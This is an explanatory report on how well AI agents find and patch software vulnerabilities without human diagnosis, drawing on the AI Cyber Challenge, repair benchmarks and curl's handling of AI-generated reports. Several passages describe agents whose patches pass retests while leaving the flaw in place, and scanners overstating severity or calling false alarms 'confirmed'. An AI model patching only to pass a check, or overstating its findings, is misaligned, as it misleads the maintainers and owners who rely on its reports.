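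## Systems that find and patch flaws without a user's diagnosis

In August 2025, seven computer systems finished the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They spent about 143 hours searching large programs for vulnerabilities and writing patches. The rules barred human help, so no user could point out a fault, explain it or approve a repair. The results therefore directly test whether AI systems can find and fix flaws without any human diagnosis.

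### The AI Cyber Challenge

The organisers put 63 vulnerabilities in open-source programs, including image libraries and healthcare software. They wrote most of these by hand so that a model could not just reproduce a published fix. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results of the seven systems.

| Result | Number | Share of the 63 planted flaws |
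|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 | 68% |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 18 | |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 | |

A flaw counted as found or patched if any of the seven systems found or patched it, so a single system would have scored lower. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Some early reports give lower percentages for the final because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70.

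The real flaws are especially good evidence because the organisers had not planted them and could not have designed the contest around them. A later analysis of the contest's records, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), counts 25 real flaws, and the systems patched 12 of them.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost per success of any kind, which could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, or a correct verdict on someone else's report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. The $8,300 figure is too high, since the money also paid for finding the real flaws and for seven teams doing much of the same work, but it gives a better idea of what the whole job cost.

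### From a search to a tested patch

The systems differed in design, but most of their patches came from the same basic procedure:

1. **Search.** The system runs the program on a huge number of varied inputs, a method called fuzzing. In most systems, a language model also reads the code, picks out suspicious places and writes short scripts that generate inputs to reach them.
2. **Reproduce.** The system keeps an input that reliably makes the program crash or misbehave. Checking tools called sanitizers, which the system builds into the program, stop it when it does something forbidden, such as reading outside its own memory, and report where that happened.
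3. **Patch.** A model reads the report and the surrounding code, works out a likely cause and writes a patch.
4. **Rebuild.** The system builds the program again with the patch. If the build fails, the error goes back to the model.
5. **Retest.** The system runs the same input again, usually along with the project's own tests. If the program still crashes or a test fails, the model tries again with the new result.

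The language models added a lot to the search. In a separate experiment, Cen Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The contest's systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed. Some of these needed an input with a complicated structure, such as a valid PDF or spreadsheet file, which random changes hardly ever produce.

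### How an input replaces a diagnosis

When the owner of the web shop reports a fault, she tells the agent that something is wrong and how to reproduce it. After the repair, she can check whether the fault is gone. For a crash, an input that triggers it serves all three purposes, and a machine can rerun exactly the same input hundreds of times.

The input that triggers the failure doesn't explain the fault, so the model still has to diagnose it. No person has to judge whether the diagnosis is right, because a patch based on a wrong one will often fail the retest. A failed test gives an agent the same advantage, but here the system also found the failure.

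The systems mostly needed an input that triggered a flaw before they could patch it. In Apache PDFBox, a program for handling PDF files, four planted flaws went unpatched because no system had triggered them. However, according to Trail of Bits, three of the 11 patches for real flaws were made without a triggering input. In the network program Shadowsocks, the organisers had planted the same mistake at five places in one long function, and some systems fixed all five after triggering only some of them.

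The contest relied on a lot of human expertise, which people supplied beforehand. The teams had two years to build their systems, and the organisers provided each program with a working build procedure and small test programs that feed inputs into it. A typical vibe-coded shop has no such test programs, so a person or an agent would have to write them first.

Much of the difference between the teams came from reliability. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through, and Cen Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only basic techniques but ran reliably would have finished in the top three. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, was more than 90% vibe-coded, though by people who understood what it was supposed to do.

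The contest shows that the strong form of the claim is false for flaws that a machine can trigger and recognise. It provides less evidence about the weak form, because no team had a user who understood the flaws and could have helped.

### When the crash stops but the flaw remains

Retesting a patch with one input shows only that this input no longer triggers the flaw. To measure how often such a retest is misleading, Cen Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the triggering inputs for all 63 planted flaws. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two reviewers then read the patches that had passed every automatic check.

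Claude Code had produced such patches for 53 flaws, but the reviewers found no correct patch for 20 of them (38%). For the other agent, the figure was 26 of 57 (46%). Some patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, without correcting the mistake that made it endless. Another patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave some pixels the wrong colour.

The contest's best systems did better, with about 84% of the winner's patches and 79% of the runner-up's correct. Two other finalists each got fewer than a third of their patches right. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch on several inputs, run more fuzzing afterwards or have a model criticise the patch.

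Shen and colleagues, whose benchmark showed that agents tend to patch the place where a program crashes, describe how this goes wrong in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. One part of mruby was supposed to pack a long list of values into a single bundle, but a number in the code was wrong, so it sometimes didn't. Another part then tried to open the missing bundle and crashed. The developers corrected the number. An agent instead added a check just before the crash, which left similar crashes possible elsewhere and could let the program keep running with the wrong values.

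A patch can also be too strict. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) discusses a crash in a PHP function that makes a list of numbers between two limits. PHP is designed to accept a limit written as text, such as "0". One possible patch rejects any mixture of numbers and text, which stops the crash and passes all of PHP's existing tests. But it fails a test that PHP's developers added with their own fix, because it causes errors in programs that use the function correctly.

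Le and colleagues collected 112 old bugs for which the developers had written such a test. They report that newer models are better at stopping the crash but only slightly better at passing the developers' tests. The right repair therefore depends partly on what the program is meant to do, even when the bug is a crash.

### Removing the danger without adding a defence

Something similar happens with flaws that don't cause a crash. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, gave seven open models 21 short programs, each with one well-known type of vulnerability. The models had to return a corrected version of each program. A repair counted only if it replaced the insecure code with a suitable defence.

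Of the 131 repairs, 101 (77%) met both conditions. In another 16%, the model removed the insecure code without adding the defence. In Rashidi's example, a repair deletes an outdated function for scrambling passwords and then stores the passwords as plain text. This is worse than the original, but a scanner that looks for the outdated function would not flag the repair.

The models did best when they could replace a bad method with a standard good one. They succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts to keep a visitor's text out of database commands. They did much worse when they had to add a missing check. Only 6 of 13 repairs properly confined file requests to one folder, and none of three restricted where a link could send a visitor. The shop's order page is also missing a check.

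Rashidi's test detected defences by searching the code for particular patterns. It may have missed good defences written in an unexpected way, so the 16% could be too high. It could also have counted defences that didn't work. The test did not include the leading commercial models.

### Repair scores from 2025 to late 2026

In September 2025, *VulnRepairEval* tested 12 models on 23 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in Python programs. Each model received the files that contained the flaw and had to find and patch it. The researchers counted a repair only if a known attack worked on the original program and failed on the patched one.

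The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 5 of the 23. Finding the flaw was the main difficulty. The six reasoning models examined more closely missed the vulnerable code in 57% to 78% of cases, even though they had the right files. One of them, DeepSeek R1, identified code that could become extremely slow but classed it as a minor risk and left it unchanged.

Working in a loop as an agent helped some models. DeepSeek V3 classified the code as safe in 87% of cases when limited to a single response, and in 26% when it worked as an agent. The number of repairs it made rose from three to six.

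Scores on newer benchmarks are much higher, although the tasks are different.

| Benchmark | What the agent received | What counted as a repair | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VulnRepairEval*, September 2025 | The vulnerable files | A known attack fails | 22% |
| Shen and colleagues, September 2026 | The project, a crashing input and a crash report | Related inputs no longer crash the program, and harmless ones still work | 59% |
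| *CWE-bench*, November 2026 | The project and a threat model | Attacks fail, and the program's functional tests pass | 67% |

Shen and colleagues also tested the three leading systems from the AI Cyber Challenge. The winner, Atlantis, solved 48.4% of their tasks with newer models and a larger budget than the other agents had. Codex, an ordinary coding agent, solved 59.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same model, the second- and third-place systems solved 42.7% and 29.6%. The researchers think some of the specialised systems' fixed procedures compensated for older models' weaknesses but now hinder newer models. So an owner may not need a special security system for this kind of repair.

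When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

### Finding unknown flaws with only a threat model

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the situation of an owner who has no idea what is wrong. The researchers inserted vulnerabilities into real open-source projects to make 250 tasks covering 185 types of weakness, including CWE-639, the type in the shop's code. They gave the agent the code and a threat model, which describes what a system has to protect and from whom, but did not tell it what the weakness was, where it was or how many places it affected.

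| Agent | Repaired on one attempt | Repaired at least once in four attempts | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| OpenCode, Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

The benchmark is better evidence than the contest against the strong form of the claim, because its flaws were much more varied and the agents did not start with a crash. Searching for flaws has also become cheap. An owner could have DeepSeek V4.1 Flash search her shop's code every day for a year for about $15, if it is no larger than the projects in the benchmark.

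The one-attempt figures better indicate what the user would get. The researchers used hidden tests to tell which of the four attempts had fixed the flaw, but the user would have four different patches and no such tests. If the four attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded 98.8% of the time. The actual figure was 79.2%, so the agent must often have failed the same tasks repeatedly. Using different agents helped more than repeating one, and the three best agents together repaired 226 of the 250 flaws at least once.

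The scores may also slightly overstate the agents' ability. GLM-5.3 repaired 42% of the flaws on one attempt here, but 28.3% on *SecProbe*, which used AI-written programs that may be closer to a vibe-coded shop.

### Errors in any program, and errors in this shop

No program should write outside its own memory. Memory errors suit automatic repair well because a sanitizer can enforce this rule without any information about the program's purpose. By contrast, whether a customer opening an order is a data leak depends on whose order it is.

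| Flaw | What a machine can observe | What it must know about the business |
|---|---|---|
| The program writes outside its memory | A sanitizer stops it | Nothing |
| A visitor's text runs as a command | A monitor detects the command | Usually nothing |
| The program never finishes a job | It exceeds a time limit | How long the job may reasonably take |
| A customer opens a stranger's order | A page that loads normally | That orders are private |

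A fuzzer could request the stranger's order a million times without reporting a flaw. Somebody first has to turn the owner's rule into a test. The procedure from the contest then works for the order page too, with the failed test in place of the crashing input.

The threat models in *CWE-bench* supply some of this missing information. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also made sure that an agent could infer every tested behaviour from its instructions. Their results therefore show that agents can repair many flaws of this kind when someone has described what needs protecting, but not how well an agent would guess a shop's rules if the owner hadn't described them.

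The results still varied with the type of flaw. The best agent for each type repaired 79.5% of flaws involving encryption and secret keys, but only 59.8% of those involving logins and 58.3% of those in which a program trusts a request it shouldn't. Access control, which includes the shop's flaw, was not one of the two hardest types.

An agent can infer some rules from the code, but this is risky when the code is wrong. If nine pages check who owns an order and one doesn't, the missing check is probably a mistake. If no page checks, the agent might conclude that everyone is supposed to see the orders.

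### What products do alone and what they ask a person to approve

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all turned this research into security products. In the uses that Google and OpenAI describe, a person still makes the final decision about a patch.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender, an agent that finds the cause of a vulnerability, writes a patch and tests it. It passes a patch on for human review only if its checks indicate that the patch fixes the cause and doesn't break anything else. During the research phase, major open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. SecurityBrief reports that Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. The 72 fixes are therefore evidence of what CodeMender can do with expert reviewers, and the count excludes any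 patches those reviewers rejected.

OpenAI's Codex Security builds a threat model of a project and then examines each saved change to the code. Where it can, it tests suspected vulnerabilities in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, this reduces false alarms and can produce a working demonstration of the flaw. Codex Security then proposes a patch. OpenAI says that the product never changes the user's code automatically, so a person has to review the patch and decide whether to use it.

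OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains why the product doesn't begin with static analysis. In OpenAI's view, the hardest vulnerabilities are usually those where the code has a security check that doesn't guarantee what it should. Finding them requires knowing what the system is meant to do. Users can correct the threat model, and OpenAI says that even small corrections can make the findings more precise. The shop's owner could make such corrections well, since she knows who should see which orders.

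ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reports in *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* that Anthropic released a competing product, Claude Code Security, shortly before OpenAI launched Codex Security. It adds that security experts still consider human review essential before an AI-written patch goes into an important system.

These products are designed for reviewers who can read code, and the shop's owner can't. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes the product as a tool for engineering and security teams. Lovable's option to repair simple, low-risk problems automatically suits her better, but it doesn't cover harder ones. Her approval of a patch she can't read adds no protection, though she can still try the patched shop with several accounts before releasing it.

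## Who checks the findings: curl and other maintainers

The maintainers of open-source projects, the programmers who decide which changes go into a program, do the checking that the shop's owner can't. They review reports of flaws from strangers, most of whom now seem to use AI. One well-documented case is curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, regularly publishes accounts of the reports the team receives and how it judges them. He estimates that curl has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions, so a bad patch could do a lot of damage.

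### Reports that nobody had checked

In 2019 curl began paying bounties for reports of genuine vulnerabilities, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them. But the reports were getting worse. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop" and that only about 5% of all submissions were genuine vulnerabilities. Many of the senders seemed to believe they were helping.

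Three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. At a rate of one genuine vulnerability per 20 reports, the team would have spent 30 to 240 hours for each vulnerability it found.

It's FOSS (2026) quotes Stenberg's rule that people should never report a flaw unless they understand it and can reproduce it. This rule resembles the strong form of the claim, applied to reporting instead of repair. However, someone can reproduce a flaw by running a script without understanding why the script works, and AI has since made such scripts much easier to produce.

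### What Joshua Rogers sent

In September 2025 Joshua Rogers, an Australian security researcher, sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems. He had found most of them with ZeroPath, a code analyser that uses AI. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that the maintainers made about 50 fixes from this list. They already ran several traditional analysers continuously and dealt with every warning, so they were surprised that a tool could still find so much. One of the bugs, a memory leak, had been in the code for over a decade.

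Rogers sent two more lists, and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle sent others. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 17 October 2025 that the maintainers had worked through all 809 issues and that about 15% had led to fixes. Most were small bugs, not vulnerabilities.

One finding shows why somebody still had to interpret the results. According to a comment in the code, callers could leave out a certain piece of information, but doing so would have crashed the program. The tool correctly identified the mismatch. The maintainers corrected the comment, because the information was never optional. An agent told only to prevent the crash might have changed the code instead.

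Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?* credits Rogers with using the scanners "the right way". He probably chose and ran his tools better than the people who sent slop. But about 85% of the issues on the combined lists did not lead to a fix, so the maintainers must have done much of the sorting.

### After the bounty ended

curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026, five days after Stenberg announced the decision in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The project also moved its reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, but returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl security moves again* that the number of reports had fallen substantially by then.

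The number of reports soon rose again, and this time they were good. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% identified genuine vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Almost all the reports involved AI. On 14 May the project received 18 reports within 24 hours. Stenberg (email, 18 May 2026) compared this to two months' worth of reports two years earlier.

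The maintainers also received larger batches of findings from AI scans. The table shows what they concluded.

| Scan | Findings | Maintainers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| An engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 treated as a confirmed vulnerability within a week |
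| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 non-bugs, 1 completely wrong |

The first row comes from *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the second from Stenberg's email of 12 June (2026) and the third from *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). In the last scan, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

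### Better users or better tools?

When someone on social media asked what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had stopped paying for reports a few weeks earlier, which may also have discouraged some of the people who sent slop.

But losing bad reporters would not produce more good reports. By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. His poll was informal, but a change at curl can't explain the trend at other projects.

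There is little evidence that the users became more skilled. Most reports come from people who have never sent curl one before, and the team usually knows nothing about their experience. Stenberg says that producing a reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw, used to be complicated for reporters and now takes "a prompt or two". Better tools therefore probably explain most of the improvement, and the end of the bounty explains some of it.

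This is evidence against a strong form of the claim as it applies to finding flaws, though the reporters still had expert maintainers to sort out their mistakes. The improvement also overloaded the maintainers. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on security reports. The maintainers accepted no security reports in July so that they could recover. Since 26 October they have handled all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, partly because they hope outsiders will share the work.

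### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic ran into the same limit on a larger scale. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which uses Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software, including more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic publishes a ledger of some of the findings. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, examined the ledger when the project was nearly five months old. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives these numbers.

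| Status in the ledger | What it means | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Anthropic has recorded a fix | 202 |
| Reported | The maintainer has the report, but Anthropic has not confirmed a fix | 2,096 |
| Not yet reported | The finding is in the ledger, but the maintainer apparently has no report | 191 |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | Anthropic no longer counts it as a separate finding | 247 |
| Total | | 2,736 |

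Anthropic had 26,153 findings in total, so about 90% were not in the ledger. VulnCheck had counted 217 fixed and 4,866 more reported by November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The number reported had more than doubled, while the number fixed had grown by 15.

The 4,866 figure may include reports that maintainers haven't read, reports they disagree with, and flaws they have fixed without Anthropic recording it, so it isn't a count of confirmed vulnerabilities that remain open. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Anthropic probably undercounts fixes, because some projects make them without announcing a vulnerability. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes when its ledger listed 202, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Anthropic also updates the ledger rarely and in bulk. The recorded number of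 fixes is therefore probably too low, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

Anthropic said in May that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. It pointed out that many of the reports were recent, but acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. Before reporting most flaws, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces them, reassesses their severity and looks for existing fixes. Anthropic also sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them, and had sent 1,129 by May.

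Of the 1,752 apparently serious findings that people had assessed by then, 90.6% were valid. Garrity doubts Anthropic's figure, which had since risen to 91.4%, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This objection is weak while most findings are unresolved, since the withdrawn and duplicate ones make up only 9% of the ledger. He has better reason to doubt the severity ratings, because among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

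Companies that used Anthropic's tools on their own code patched vulnerabilities much faster, fixing more than 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says this is largely because the companies didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers.

### What a maintainer checks

A maintainer must answer four main questions before accepting and releasing a patch. Models can now help with all four, but they are much better at some than others.

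| Question | What a model can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw real? | Write a script that triggers it | Decide whether the program was supposed to prevent it |
| Can an attacker reach it? | Look for a route and try an attack | Judge whether anyone uses the program that way |
| Does the patch break anything? | Write the patch and run the tests | Consider what users rely on that no test covers |
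| Will users install it? | Draft the announcement | Get whoever controls each copy to update it |

The three false alarms from Mythos described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions. A script could have reproduced that behaviour without showing that it was a security flaw. Maintainers can also find it difficult to judge whether a flaw is a security problem. In April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided that it was just a bug, as he explains in his email of 18 April.

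**Can an attacker reach it?** Rogers's first report to curl correctly identified a security flaw in an old login feature for file transfers. But the feature was so broken in other ways that no attacker could have reached the flaw, so the maintainers removed the feature. More recently, AI tools have been finding combinations of curl's settings that cause trouble but that hardly anyone would use. A model can show that such a combination causes trouble, but it has little information about how people use curl.

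The maintainers take some flaws seriously even when they are hard to exploit. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. An attack would have required an upload of about the right size and detailed knowledge of the victim's system, and Stenberg thought the most likely result was just a crash. The team still rated the flaw high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

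**Does the patch break anything?** Some of the patches that came with the November scan were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Existing tests catch only some mistakes, as the experiments with automated patching also showed. Patches written by people can also break things. When Stenberg made curl ignore a stray dot after a numerical web address, at least one user complained because they had expected an error.

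The completely wrong finding in November was more dangerous. The proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove. The maintainers recognised this because they knew why the code was written as it was.

A large US power company asked Stenberg to update an old, vulnerable copy of curl's library on its Windows computers. He couldn't, because another application had installed the copy and only that application's maker could safely replace it. In *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32*, Stenberg (2026) advises finding out which application installed the file. Even a perfect patch would not have protected these computers until somebody identified that application.

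### An owner with no maintainer to ask

The shop's owner doesn't have to write a public announcement or find out which old versions are affected. Her shop runs in one place, so every customer gets a repair as soon as she publishes it. Severity also matters less to her, because she can have an agent fix a minor bug for a few dollars without asking anyone's permission.

Because she knows the business, she could dismiss a warning that warehouse staff can see customers' addresses, but she couldn't judge one about how the shop encrypts its connections.

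Suppose the shop owner received 45 findings of the same quality as curl's in November and told her agent to act on all of them. Forty-one would concern real problems, though the patches might still need work. Three would lead to pointless changes, and one would make the shop less secure. A maintainer caught that one at curl, but the owner would have to catch it herself by asking the agent to demonstrate each attack on a copy of the shop before and after the patch. If an attack failed before the patch and succeeded afterwards, she would know to reject the patch even if she didn't understand the code. This wouldn't help if the agent tested the wrong attack, and she would have no colleague to point that out.
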